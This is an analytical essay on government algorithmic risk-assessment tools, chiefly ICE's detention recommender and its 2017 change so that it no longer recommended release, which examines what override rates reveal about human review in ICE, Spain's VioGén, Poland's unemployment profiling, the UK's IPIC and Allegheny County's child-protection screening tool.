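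Other outsiders had seen parts of the tool. Evans and Koulish quote a legal scholar's account of an early review in which the UN refugee agency found the method "heavily weighted in favour of detention". The American Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015) lists documents that the council and a Yale Law School clinic had obtained, including an officers' manual, management memos, training slides and a record of problems during the rollout.

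That list makes it hard to believe that DHS had no records of the tool's rules, as it told Evans and Koulish in November 2014. ICE's first reference guide dated from May 2012, more than two years earlier. Evans and Koulish sued in February 2016, and even after the settlement their lawyers had to press DHS three times, the last in April 2018, for what it had agreed to hand over.

The settlement gave Evans and Koulish an unusual advantage, because where DHS had certified that it had released everything in a category, they could treat a gap as proof that a document did not exist. This doesn't settle whether notice was given in 2017, because general announcements of new scoring were not among the certified categories.

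The public learned of the 2017 change much faster, but only because Reuters reported it on 20 June 2018. A month later the New York Civil Liberties Union asked ICE for records on the tool, including any changes since January 2016, and attached the request to a lawsuit, *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2018). The group complained that ICE had not made the changes public and that civil rights groups did not know how to advise the people affected. It relied on the Reuters article for its account of the tool's new behaviour.

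The news coverage was partly wrong. According to the headline of Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*, the tool recommended detention "100% of the time", but an ICE spokesman, Matthew Bourke, told reporters that it could still make no recommendation and leave the case to the officer, which was correct. He also said the tool could still make recommendations on bond. That conflicts with the released rules, since ICE had removed the bond recommendation for everyone in February 2015. Perhaps ICE had restored it by 2018, or perhaps Bourke was describing an older version. Nobody outside the agency could check, because the current rules were unpublished.

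### An error that nobody could see whole

The clearest harm from this secrecy is the apparent coding mistake in the mandatory detention module, which treated removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders as if the law required detention.

The mistake was hard to spot because the module ran automatically. A supervisor who knew the statute well could have caught the error in a single case, but would have had to override a recommendation that appeared to be required by law. ICE told the detained person in a notice that they were not eligible for review by a judge.

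Koulish notes that a person in mandatory detention can ask an immigration judge to review whether their conviction makes detention mandatory. But to do so, these detainees had to insist on a hearing after ICE had told them in writing that they could not have one. They probably had to do this without a lawyer and without seeing the rule that had classified them. A judge who heard such a case might correct the classification without learning that the same line of code was affecting others.

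Finding the error required comparing the tool's list with the statute, which Evans and Koulish could do only after DHS released the rules. They reported the error in 2020, seven years after the national rollout. A lawyer given the list in 2013 might have found the error in an afternoon. This supports publishing a tool's legal rules more strongly than publishing its risk points, because a mandatory detention rule has a correct answer that anyone can look up.

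### The 2024 audit

In an audit published on 12 June 2024, the Inspector General raised a different concern, that ICE was releasing dangerous people because its officers used the tool inconsistently. HSToday reports that in the year to September 2023, ICE completed no assessment for 79,977 of 244,376 people in its custody, or 33%, down from 43% the year before. The New York and Newark offices completed every required assessment, while Houston completed 31.1% and Denver 24.7%.

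The auditors also found that officers in San Antonio understood that everyone in custody needed an assessment, while officers in Houston claimed that each field office could "do things their way". Officers who disagreed about whether they had to use the tool are unlikely to have shared an accurate understanding of its settings, at least by 2023.

The Inspector General had reason to fear the effects of releases. Over the two years, ICE released 11,754 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, including 328 it had rated a high risk to public safety. In a sample of 266 of these releases, officers and supervisors did not give a sufficient reason for 190, or 71%. Some of the decisions may have been sound, since the tool leaves out facts that matter. But without a proper reason on file, an auditor cannot tell a careful release from a careless one, and a careless one can harm someone who had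 no part in the decision. Skipping the assessment altogether is also bad for detainees, because officers use its first module to check for serious illness, pregnancy and dependent children.

The tool had rated 11,608 of the 11,754 people a high flight risk, but that figure does not show how many of them were likely to abscond. If ICE was still using the 2015 points, the tool would have given that rating to most people who had entered without authorisation in the previous nine years, including many with families and fixed addresses. HSToday does not say which version ICE was using.

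By subtraction, ICE completed about 338,000 assessments in the two years, but HSToday reports that the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people, which is slightly more. The two counts may cover different groups, or some people may have gone through the process twice. If the counts are roughly comparable, the tool recommended detention for almost everyone, and almost every release went against its recommendation.

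The same watchdog had been much less confident in the tool nine years earlier. In February 2015, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) called it "not effective in determining which aliens to release or under what conditions". The 2024 audit, at least as HSToday describes it, tested whether staff justified departing from the tool's advice to detain, not whether the advice was good. HSToday also does not report a similar test for people whom ICE detained despite low ratings. A supervisor who detained such a person would not have had to give a written reason, because the tool made no release recommendation to override.

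The audit recommended that ICE put an office in charge of the process and adopt a formal policy on when officers must use the tool and how they should justify their decisions. ICE accepted both recommendations and expected to finish by 29 November 2024. As HSToday reports them, neither recommendation would require ICE to tell officers when the scoring changes.

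## What happened when the tool stopped recommending release

The files ICE has released don't show whether officers knew that the tool could no longer recommend release. The officers' decisions give some indirect evidence, because ICE made the change overnight, on 5 June 2017, and kept a record of each recommendation and what followed. Using these records, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated that the change cut releases by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%, counting release on bond as well as outright release.

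This is strong evidence that an agency can carry out a policy by changing a tool's configuration. It is much weaker evidence about what officers knew, because the records show what they decided but not what ICE had told them.

### How the comparison works

Simply comparing 2016 with 2018 would mix the tool's effect with that of a new enforcement policy. About three weeks after President Trump's executive order of January 2017, Secretary of Homeland Security John Kelly instructed officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever a person's criminal history. ICE then took many more low-risk people into custody. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* attributed the rise in detentions of people with little or no criminal history to the software, but some of that rise would probably have happened anyway.

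To get around this, Hausman used a method called regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions from just before a sudden change with decisions from just after it. Someone whom ICE processed on 2 June 2017 was probably much like someone it processed on 8 June, and the officers and the president were the same. In a simple version of the method, the researcher fits this equation:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau D_i + f(t_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

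$Y_i$ is 1 if ICE released person $i$ and 0 if it did not. $t_i$ is the number of days from the change to the decision, and $f$ is a smooth curve that allows for any existing trend, such as officers growing stricter over the spring. $D_i$ is 0 before the change and 1 after it, $\alpha$ is the starting level, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything particular to the person. $\tau$ then measures the sudden shift in the release rate on the day of the change, a drop of about five percentage points.

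When the tool stopped recommending release, it also began leaving cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. As a result, it recommended detention in more than nine in ten cases.

Officers who judged each person independently would have had to start overriding "detain" recommendations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the tool had recommended detention for 75 people in 100, and officers had released none of them and 10 of the other 25. After the change, the tool recommends detention for 92. Officers whose own judgement had not changed would still release about 10 people, but doing so would now mean overriding "detain" about seven times in every hundred cases.

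Hausman found that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. When they did choose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them, which offset part of the increase.

### What else changed that day

The method attributes everything that changed on 5 June to the tool, but ICE altered both the flight-risk scores and the recommendations. Hausman acknowledges that he can't separate their effects. He also had no demographic data, so he couldn't test whether the change affected some nationalities more than others.

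The new flight-risk scores affect how the officers should be judged. An officer who saw "low flight risk" beside "detain" and agreed did so despite a visible mismatch. If the tool had started to rate the same person a high flight risk, the officer would have seen no mismatch.

Figures from New York suggest that the scores changed a great deal. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analysed records from ICE's New York City office for 2013 to 2019, which the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained. By their count, 153 of the 1,447 people whom the office detained without bond in 2016 (11%) had a high flight-risk rating. In 2018, 2,355 of 3,243 (73%) had one.

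Part of that increase may reflect a change in whom ICE arrested. But arrests alone can't easily explain why the number of detainees with a high public safety risk and a low flight risk fell from 626 to 178 while total detentions more than doubled. The yearly counts don't show when the ratings shifted, though the share at high flight risk in 2017, 53%, falls in between.

Higher flight-risk scores alone could have turned referrals into recommendations to detain. Under the 2015 rules, the tool referred a person with medium public safety risk to the supervisor if their flight risk was low, but recommended detention if it was high. Among people detained in New York with medium public safety risk, the number with low flight risk fell from 383 in 2016 to 221 in 2018, while the number with high flight risk rose from 17 to 764.

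### New York before and after the change

The people most directly affected were those at low risk on both scales, because they were nearly the only ones for whom the tool had still recommended release. Hausman counted them in *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), which he wrote for the plaintiffs in a New York lawsuit against ICE. He had been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019, but his counts come from ICE's own spreadsheets.

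The table uses his yearly figures. The split within 2017 comes from subtracting the earlier years from his totals up to 5 June.

| Period | People at low risk on both scales | Tool recommended release | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 66 (58%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 123 (79%) |
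| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 85 (96%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 158 (97%) |

The detention rate for low-risk people rose by 39 percentage points between 2016 and 2018, and 21 of those points came before the tool changed. The numbers are small and vary a lot (the rate in 2015 was almost as high as in early 2017), so the exact split is unreliable. Still, New York was clearly detaining more low-risk people before June.

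Part of the increase in detention came before the tool's recommendations changed, so the software can't have caused that part. Hausman's declaration obscures this by comparing the whole period from January 2013 to 5 June 2017, when ICE detained 53% of low-risk people without bond, with the period afterwards, when it detained 96%. It concludes that the change in the tool's recommendations "precipitated" the change in decisions. His 2025 article largely avoids the problem by looking for a sudden jump on 5 June 2017, although a steep trend just beforehand makes any such jump harder to measure.

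According to the declaration, in 2018 the tool recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 people at low risk on both scales. It made no recommendation for the other 144, leaving the decision to a supervisor. Supervisors detained at least 139 of those 144 without bond, which did not require overriding the tool.

The same data cast doubt on the ICE spokesman's 2018 claim that the tool could still recommend bond. In New York, the tool last recommended bond on 13 February 2015, and it did not do so in any of the next 11,185 decisions, up to September 2019.

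### Ignorance, obedience or preference

Few officers resisted the new recommendations, possibly for different reasons. Some may not have known about the change and trusted the tool as before. Others may have known and obeyed what they took to be the new policy. Still others may have wanted to detain more people all along, in which case the change removed an obstacle. Some officers may have had more than one of these reasons.

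The main result was that releases dropped suddenly on the day the tool changed, while overrides hardly rose. This fits well with officers trusting the tool and not knowing it had changed.

Before June 2017, according to Hausman, officers overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode its detention recommendations. This pattern fits poorly with automation bias, because officers who trusted the tool should have followed both kinds of recommendation.

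Officers in New York must soon have noticed that something was different, even if nobody had explained it. Release recommendations had been rare nationally in the tool's early days, but in early 2017 the tool recommended release in 148 of 1,003 New York cases, or about one in seven. The office went from nearly seven release recommendations a week to none. Yet it kept detaining about 96% of the lowest-risk people for more than two years.

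Officers' ignorance of the change may have mattered more in the first few weeks. A supervisor who had always seen "release" for people at low risk on both scales, and now saw "supervisor to determine", might have assumed that the tool had found a problem. The confusion could have lasted longer in offices where release recommendations were rare. The question is harder to settle because the 2025 estimate depends most on the period around the change, when officers were also most likely to be unaware of it.

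Obedience would explain why New York became stricter before the software changed. Koulish and Evans tracked how often the New York office overrode the tool for people with a low public safety rating. The rate rose from about 15% in February 2017, the month of Kelly's instructions, to almost 40% in May. Obedience would also explain why supervisors began to reverse more of their officers' releases. Supervisors unaware of a new policy would have had less reason to do so, especially since the tool now recommended detaining some people for whom its recommendation would previously have been more lenient.

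The override rate fell again in June because supervisors had no more release recommendations to override. The drop doesn't mean that they had come to agree with the tool's recommendations.

Koulish and Evans argue that the spring overrides helped cause the June change because officers "trained the risk algorithm" through their dissent. ICE had adjusted the tool to fit its supervisors' decisions in 2014, but no memo has emerged giving that reason for the 2017 change. DHS attributed the change to the executive order, which could have led separately to the overrides in the spring and the new software in June.

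But if officers were already obeying the order, it is odd that releases fell by half in June. ICE may have sent out an instruction with the update, in which case the estimate of the tool's effect would include the effect of that instruction. Or the order may have left officers some discretion to release people, until they took the new recommendations as a sign that headquarters no longer wanted them to use it.

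An earlier change to the tool shows that officers could follow it closely even when ICE had announced the change. In 2014 the tool recommended bond for 580 people in New York, and supervisors set it for 559, though not necessarily for the same people. ICE notified its field office directors of new scoring on 11 February 2015, and the tool made its last bond recommendation two days later. In 2016 supervisors set bond once in 1,524 decisions, although they still had the power to set it. New arrest priorities had changed the mix of people in custody by then, but it is hard to believe that only one of them was suitable for bond. So a sharp fall like the one in June 2017 does not show that officers were unaware of a change to the tool.

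**Preference** has the most data behind it. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied records of 1.4 million risk assessments from 2012 to 2016. They measured "dissent", meaning a recorded disagreement with the tool by an officer or supervisor, and compared the rates for people with low and high public safety ratings:

| Version of the tool | Dissent, low public safety risk | Dissent, high public safety risk | Gap |
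|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (2012 to 2013) | 32.6% | 17.8% | 14.9 points |
| 6.3 (2015 to 2016) | 20.3% | 1.7% | 18.6 points |

Officers disagreed with the second version of the tool less often overall than with the first, partly because ICE had edited it to reduce disagreement. But almost all the remaining disagreement concerned low-risk people.

Low-risk and high-risk cases differ in other ways, and Koulish and Calvo used a standard method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to allow for some of them. With $L$ for low-risk cases and $H$ for high-risk ones, it splits the gap in average dissent into two parts:

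$$\bar{y}_L - \bar{y}_H = (\bar{x}_L - \bar{x}_H)\,\beta_H + \bar{x}_L\,(\beta_L - \beta_H)$$

The $\bar{x}$ terms are average features of the cases, such as flight risk, office workload and the time to the next election, and the $\beta$ terms measure how strongly dissent varies with each feature. The first part of the sum is the gap due to differences between the cases. The rest comes from officers responding differently to similar features, which Koulish and Calvo call punitive bias. This bias accounted for 4.7 points of the gap in version 2.3 and 9.9 points in version 6.3.

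"Bias" is too strong a word for that remainder, which also includes the effect of anything the data left out. Officers might have disagreed with the tool because of a local rule on drunk driving, or because they knew of a threat that it did not count.

Changes in dissent while the tool stayed the same are more persuasive. Under version 6.3, overall dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. On 26 September 2016, the union representing ICE officers endorsed Trump. Dissent from low-risk ratings averaged 26% over the surrounding six weeks, but reached 43.5% the day after the endorsement and 53.1% the next day. The rise was brief. Its size is uncertain because a regression table in the same paper gives low-risk dissent over those weeks as only 7.4%. Even so, the pattern looks more like officers expressing a view than deferring to a machine.

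Officers had not always preferred detention, however. In 2014, ICE's New York office released about three-quarters of the people whom the tool recommended releasing and set bond for most of the rest. It detained without bond an estimated 19 of those 234 people, compared with 49 of 79 in 2015, 35 of 82 in 2016, and 116 of 148 in the first five months of 2017. These detention counts are rough estimates from the office's figures, and they assume that ICE detained every low-risk person for whom the tool did not recommend release.

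A preference for detention can still explain a sudden drop in releases in June 2017 if staff found it easier to follow the tool than to override it. Some may have mildly favoured detention, but not enough to write the explanation required to override a release recommendation. The recommendation also gave a supervisor some protection if the person later absconded or committed a crime. After the change, staff often had to explain a release but not a detention, and a supervisor who chose release had no recommendation to point to.

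On this evidence, the simplest explanation, that officers trusted the tool and were unknowingly misled by it, is the least convincing of the three, at least for New York after the first few weeks. It is harder to tell whether officers were following orders or their own preferences, because after January 2017 those who wanted to detain more people were also under orders to be stricter. Hausman suggests that the pattern may reflect ICE officers' lack of independence, but he did not measure what they knew or wanted. Doing so would require the text and date of any notice ICE sent with the update. If offices received the notice on different days, researchers could check whether releases fell when it arrived or when the software changed.

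### Judges who can say no

Hausman compares his results with override rates from criminal courts, where judges answer to no supervisor in a particular case. This gives some idea of how much ICE's chain of command mattered. One comparison uses *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2020), a study of sentencing in Virginia, where the tool recommended for or against diversion, a sentence other than prison or jail.

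| Who decided | Overrode the lenient recommendation | Overrode the strict recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half the time | Almost never |
| Judges setting bail, in one set of figures | 12% | Over half the time |
| Virginia judges at sentencing | 57% | 27% |

The Virginia judges, like the ICE officers, were more willing to reject lenient recommendations than severe ones. But the ICE officers almost never rejected severe recommendations, and Hausman knows of no court where judges rejected them so rarely.

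The law, rather than the officers, could explain part of the difference. Koulish and Evans (2021) found that about 18% of people in ICE custody were subject to mandatory detention because of their removal charges, and that almost 55% were in some expedited process without a scheduled hearing before an immigration judge. ICE could not easily have released many of these people, whatever an officer thought of the recommendation.

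But this can't account for most of what happened in New York. According to Hausman's declaration, in 2018 ICE denied release there in 1,854 cases that it had not marked as mandatory detention. That year it released 45 people and set bond for one. Even if all 46 were legally eligible for release, ICE let out at most about 2.4% of those who were eligible.

Changing a tool's recommendations can also influence judges, despite their independence. Hausman cites Albright's work on bail in Kentucky as showing that the effects on their decisions can be large. Judges who often override a tool may still decide differently, on average, after an agency changes the tool's settings.

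Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Like the ICE study, theirs looked for a sudden change in outcomes on the date the policy began. The use of bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%, but both effects disappeared within two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

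Texas is an imperfect comparison for New York, where 96% of the lowest-risk people were still being detained in 2019. The Texas policy gave scores to judges who had been deciding without them, which made their decisions more lenient. ICE took one recommendation away from officers who had used the tool for years, under an administration that wanted more detention. Perhaps the Texas judges returned to old habits because nobody stopped them, while ICE's officers had orders, and in many cases inclinations of their own, that agreed with the tool. If so, restoring the release recommendation alone might not return releases to their earlier level. New York's officers were already rejecting most release recommendations in the months before ICE removed them.

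## What override rates in other agencies can and cannot show

ICE officers rejected many recommendations to release people but almost none to detain them. A single override rate would have hidden this pattern. Critics of risk scores still often cite one low rate as proof of rubber-stamping, and a well-known example comes from Spain.

### Spain's 95%

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. When a woman reports him, an officer marks on a form whether warning signs such as threats, weapons and extreme jealousy are present or absent. The form had 39 items in 2018 and 35 from March 2019. The software adds up weighted points and returns one of five levels: unappreciated (no risk detected), low, medium, high or extreme. Each level commits the police to a set of protective measures.

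*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas, the algorithm-auditing group that published it, took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. So did González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas (2018) in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book published by the Spanish Interior Ministry. Several publications repeat the figure, but they all rely on that one study, so the repetition is not additional evidence.

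The figure also dates from 2014. The ministry introduced a new protocol in 2016, changed the form again in 2019, and launched a successor, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the figure can't show how officers treat the current system.

Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers did not change the score, but the figure counts cases, not officers. The same figure could result if every officer changed one score in twenty, or if one officer in twenty changed every score and the rest changed none.

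At the end of each assessment, the officer sees a summary of their answers and indicates whether they agree with the automatic result. An officer who disagrees must choose another level and give reasons. Eticas reports that officers can only raise the level, a limit that González Álvarez and colleagues do not mention when they describe this step. If Eticas is right, the 95% agreement rate includes cases where the officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it.

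Eticas concludes that officers "are delegating their agency onto the system". That may be true of many, particularly when they are busy. But the officer supplied every answer behind the result and may agree with it because it matches what those answers were meant to convey. An officer who expects the result to be too low can also mark a doubtful sign as present before the software calculates it. The override rate would not show either this judgement or the carelessness of an officer who rushed through the form and then agreed with the result.

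The ministry's own research contains a hint of such judgement. González Álvarez and colleagues found some differences between the levels the follow-up form was giving in practice and those from its validation. This did not surprise them, because they expected officers to use the system according to "su mejor criterio y experiencia" (their best judgement and experience). However, they do not show that officers adjusted their answers to get a particular level.

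The ministry defends the system on the grounds that the estimate does not rest on a machine alone, since the investigating officers can correct it. Yet González Álvarez and colleagues also say the automatic formula is meant to reduce subjectivity among tens of thousands of assessors. Frequent corrections would bring some of that subjectivity back, so although critics see 95% agreement as a failure, the ministry can regard it as a success.

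Outsiders have been unable to settle the matter. Eticas offered to audit the system confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted or gave it access to the original data. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness. Eticas had to use public records of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. Such records can show that the tool rated some women too low, but not how often officers were right to accept its result.

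### Poland, where the rules discouraged changes

Poland introduced a profiling tool for unemployed people in 2014. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes how job-centre staff used it to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles after a computer-based interview. The question about a person's main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The tool put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III, and the profile determined what help they could apply for.

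The very low override rate that critics often quote for the Polish tool is unconfirmed. Even a confirmed figure would be hard to interpret because, as HIIG notes, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A clerk could be certain that someone needed training and still leave the profile unchanged. The low rate would then reflect what the ministry allowed, and would be weak evidence of whether the clerk trusted the computer.

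The people affected could do little about a wrong profile either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool shut many unemployed people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. A clerk who objected to a result but could not change it would not have helped them.

The Labour Ministry resisted requests for details of the tool, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to go to court before it could publish the questions and scoring rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that some unemployed people then tailored their answers to get a better profile, and that the government decided to scrap the system. The tailored answers changed the result without anyone overriding it, and a Spanish officer can also change a result without an override by marking one more warning sign.

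### When there is no clear recommendation to override

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose which cases its staff should look at next. It described the tool to the ICO, the UK's information rights regulator, which ruled in November 2024 on a request for information about it. IPIC applies "business rules" that include or exclude records based on set conditions and recommend the next immigration action to consider. The Home Office argues that the tool lets staff spend their time on casework rather than on searching for the next suitable record.

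An official who accepts such a recommendation has agreed only to consider an action. They may then review the file and find a good reason to do nothing. If the system logs this as an acceptance, the official seems to have approved the recommendation automatically, despite having made a real decision. The override rate also leaves out everyone the rules failed to select. An urgent case that met none of the conditions would produce no recommendation for an official to reject.

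Critics of IPIC complain that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. If true, this would give staff a reason to accept doubtful recommendations, but neither the claim nor any override rate for the tool has been confirmed.

ICE's "Hurricane Score" is even harder to assess this way. It applies to people ICE supervises outside detention while their cases are pending, and rates from 1 to 5 the risk that they will stop checking in. Fortune (2024) reported on a letter in which DHS's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, listed some of the factors: the person's number of violations, their time in the programme and whether they have a travel document. He wrote that officers consider the score along with other information.

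DHS makes a similar case in its inventory of AI uses, whose 2025 edition appeared in January 2026 (Nextgov, *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*, 2026). The inventory entry on the website DHS AI Explorer says the score helps officers review information on thousands of people quickly while "maintaining individualized assessments". Officers review each case periodically, but the entry's claim about individual assessment is not evidence of how officers conduct those reviews.

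The Hurricane Score has no confirmed override rate, and it isn't obvious what one would measure, because a score of 4 is not an instruction. An officer who sees a 4 and keeps a woman on her present level of supervision may have rejected the score, or considered it and decided that her present supervision was enough. The score could also influence officers heavily without their decisions showing whether they agreed with it. One way to measure this influence would be to record what officers intend before they see the score and what they decide afterwards. Another would be to withhold the score in randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions.

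### What it costs to disagree

An agency decides how much work an override takes when it designs the form. In VioGén, an officer who agrees with the risk level gives one answer, but to change it the officer must select a new level and give reasons. ICE put a similar burden on its supervisors.

Writing the reasons for an override may take less work than providing the protection that follows. Suppose a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk from medium to high. The police must then watch her home and workplace frequently instead of occasionally and, if they haven't already, urge her to move to a shelter or a relative's home. Eticas reports that they must also reassess her case within 7 days rather than every 30. The extra protection could save her life, but the officer's colleagues have to make time for it. An officer in an overstretched unit might reasonably worry about taking that time from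 another woman.

Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, but gives no figures for the size of the effect. If the finding is right, the override rate depends partly on staffing and may fall in a busy month even if neither the tool nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

An agency could make it easier for officers to override the score by no longer asking for reasons, but those reasons are useful. González Álvarez and colleagues point out that they help the ministry improve the system, and a supervisor needs them to judge whether an override was sensible. Asking for reasons in every case would treat agreement and disagreement alike, but it would add paperwork and probably produce many copied sentences. Requiring reasons for all overrides and a random sample of agreements would take less work. Officers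 would not know in advance which agreements the system would pick.

The agency could also ask officers to choose a risk level before they see the tool's. An officer who had already written "high" would at least notice when the screen showed "low". This might not work well in Spain, where the officer may guess the result while completing the form, or at ICE, where the officer might learn to write down whatever the tool usually recommended.

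Ranking agencies by their override rates makes little sense because overriding the tool takes more effort in some agencies than in others. A 5% rate where an override takes one click suggests more agreement with the tool than a 5% rate where it takes a report and a week of extra patrols. Changes in one agency's rate over time can also mislead. At ICE, editing the tool to match supervisors' habits could lower the rate without changing any decisions.

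### Two tools with the same override rate

Even if nothing discouraged reviewers from overriding and they recorded every override properly, the override rate would not be enough to tell whether review worked. In an invented example, two agencies each handle 10,000 cases. The first uses Tool A, which is wrong in 5% of cases. Its reviewers catch 80% of the errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct results. The second uses Tool B, which is wrong in 40% of cases. Its reviewers catch only 10% of the errors and wrongly override 1.5% of the correct results. Both agencies override about 5% of cases, but 100 errors remain at the first and 3,600 at the second.

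| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 500 | 4,000 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 400 | 400 |
| Correct results they wrongly override | 95 | 90 |
| All overrides | 495 (4.95%) | 490 (4.90%) |
| Errors nobody catches | 100 (1%) | 3,600 (36%) |

The override rates are almost identical, but the second agency leaves 36 times as many errors in place. In general, if $e$ is the tool's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that reviewers catch and $w$ the share of correct results they wrongly override, then the override rate $O$ and the rate of uncaught errors $U$ are:

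$$O = ec + (1 - e)w \qquad\qquad U = e(1 - c)$$

Someone who knows only the override rate, $O$, has one equation with three unknowns. Many combinations of tool quality and reviewer care will produce the same rate.

Checking whether the overrides were right doesn't solve the problem. Under Tool A, 400 of the 495 overrides are right (81%), and under Tool B, 400 of 490 are (82%). An inspector who examined only the overrides would conclude that the reviewers using Tool B were slightly better. The DHS Inspector General's 2024 audit of ICE had this weakness when it sampled releases that went against the tool's advice.

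The critics' argument becomes much stronger when someone has measured the tool's error rate independently. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than they make overrides, so the uncaught errors must be at least the difference between the two rates:

$$U \geq e - O$$

For Tool B, the minimum is 40% minus 4.9%, so at least 35.1% of all cases must contain an uncaught error, however good the reviewers' reasons. For Tool A, the minimum is close to zero. Suppose an independent check found that VioGén rated 15% of women too low, and officers still changed only 5% of results. They would then be missing at least two-thirds of those women. Nobody has published such a check, so we can't conclude this from the 95% figure alone.

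A high override rate calls for the same caution, because judges who reject a tool's advice half the time may be correcting its mistakes or making mistakes of their own.

### What an auditor would need

The most useful addition would be a random sample of the results that officers accepted. If an auditor drew 200 accepted cases from each agency in the example, about 2 would be wrong under Tool A and about 76 under Tool B. Reviewers should reassess the files without seeing the tool's result or the officer's decision, because either could sway them.

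Errors are easier to define in an invented example than in police work. If the file shows that a man threatened his wife with a knife and the officer marked no weapon, someone made a mistake. But if the tool rates a woman as low risk and her husband attacks her a month later, the rating may still have been correct, because some women rated low risk can be expected to be attacked. An auditor would have to check individual files for factual mistakes, and separately check whether attacks among all the women rated low risk were as rare as the rating implied.

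The second check is difficult because the rating affects what happens next. A woman rated high may escape another attack because the police watched her house. González Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge this effect, since they expect more repeat violence among women whom the police judged to be at risk but protected less. The auditor therefore needs to know both each woman's risk level and the protection she received. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons, which is understandable when the women in that group would have to go without protection.

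Auditors could measure more directly what share of errors officers catch by giving them constructed files with known mistakes, in a training exercise where nobody's safety depends on the answer. Officers who knew it was a test would probably take more care than usual, so the result would be a best case. If they still missed most of the mistakes, the agency would have little basis for claiming that its ordinary review was catching them.

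The agency's own logs could supply much of the rest. They should show whether each override made the result stricter or more lenient, which level it started from, and how long the officer had the case open. The starting level matters in VioGén, for example, because 87% of its active cases in 2021 were in the two lowest levels. An overall agreement rate would mostly reflect those cases and could hide very different behaviour in the few high-risk ones.

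The logs should also keep answers that the officer changed before accepting the result, and identify the tool's version. Without the version, an auditor could mistake the effect of a new threshold for a change in the officers' behavior. For IPIC, the auditor would need a sample of the cases that the business rules left out, because officials received no recommendation in those cases that they could have rejected.

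## What child-protection workers did with correct and faulty scores

An override rate is much more informative when researchers know which of the tool's results were wrong. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a tool that scores reports to its child-protection hotline. The county later discovered that a fault had caused the tool to show workers wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with workers' decisions.

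Workers followed faulty scores less often than correct ones, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. This is the best field evidence that a reviewer can add something to a risk score. It is much less clear whether the workers noticed anything wrong with the scores.

### How the fault arose

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records on everyone named in a report, including past contact with child-protection services and the courts. For each child, it estimates the chances of placement outside the home and of another report. It converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for placement, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in", which means the report should go to an investigator. A worker can still close the report if a supervisor agrees.

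The fault lay in the live link to the county's databases. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. For example, the screen might show a placement score of 13 and no label for a boy who should score 19, because the tool missed several earlier reports against his mother. A false zero could also raise a score if it replaced a value that normally lowers it.

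De-Arteaga and colleagues reran the model with the correct inputs and compared each new score with the one the worker had seen. Most pairs were equal or close. They excluded families who were already under investigation and reports that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those reports.

| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Label shown | 66% |
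| Label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, recalculated score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers closed 43% of the reports that carried the label by mistake, compared with 34% of all labelled reports. The gap between mistakenly and correctly labelled reports is wider than this, because the 34% includes the mistaken labels. Workers still sent more than half of the wrongly labelled families for investigation. Not all of those decisions were errors, since a family can score below 18 and still need a visit.

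Workers handled scores that were too low better than scores that were too high. Reports that should have carried the label went to an investigator about equally often whatever score the tool showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, workers compensated clearly only at the top of the scale.

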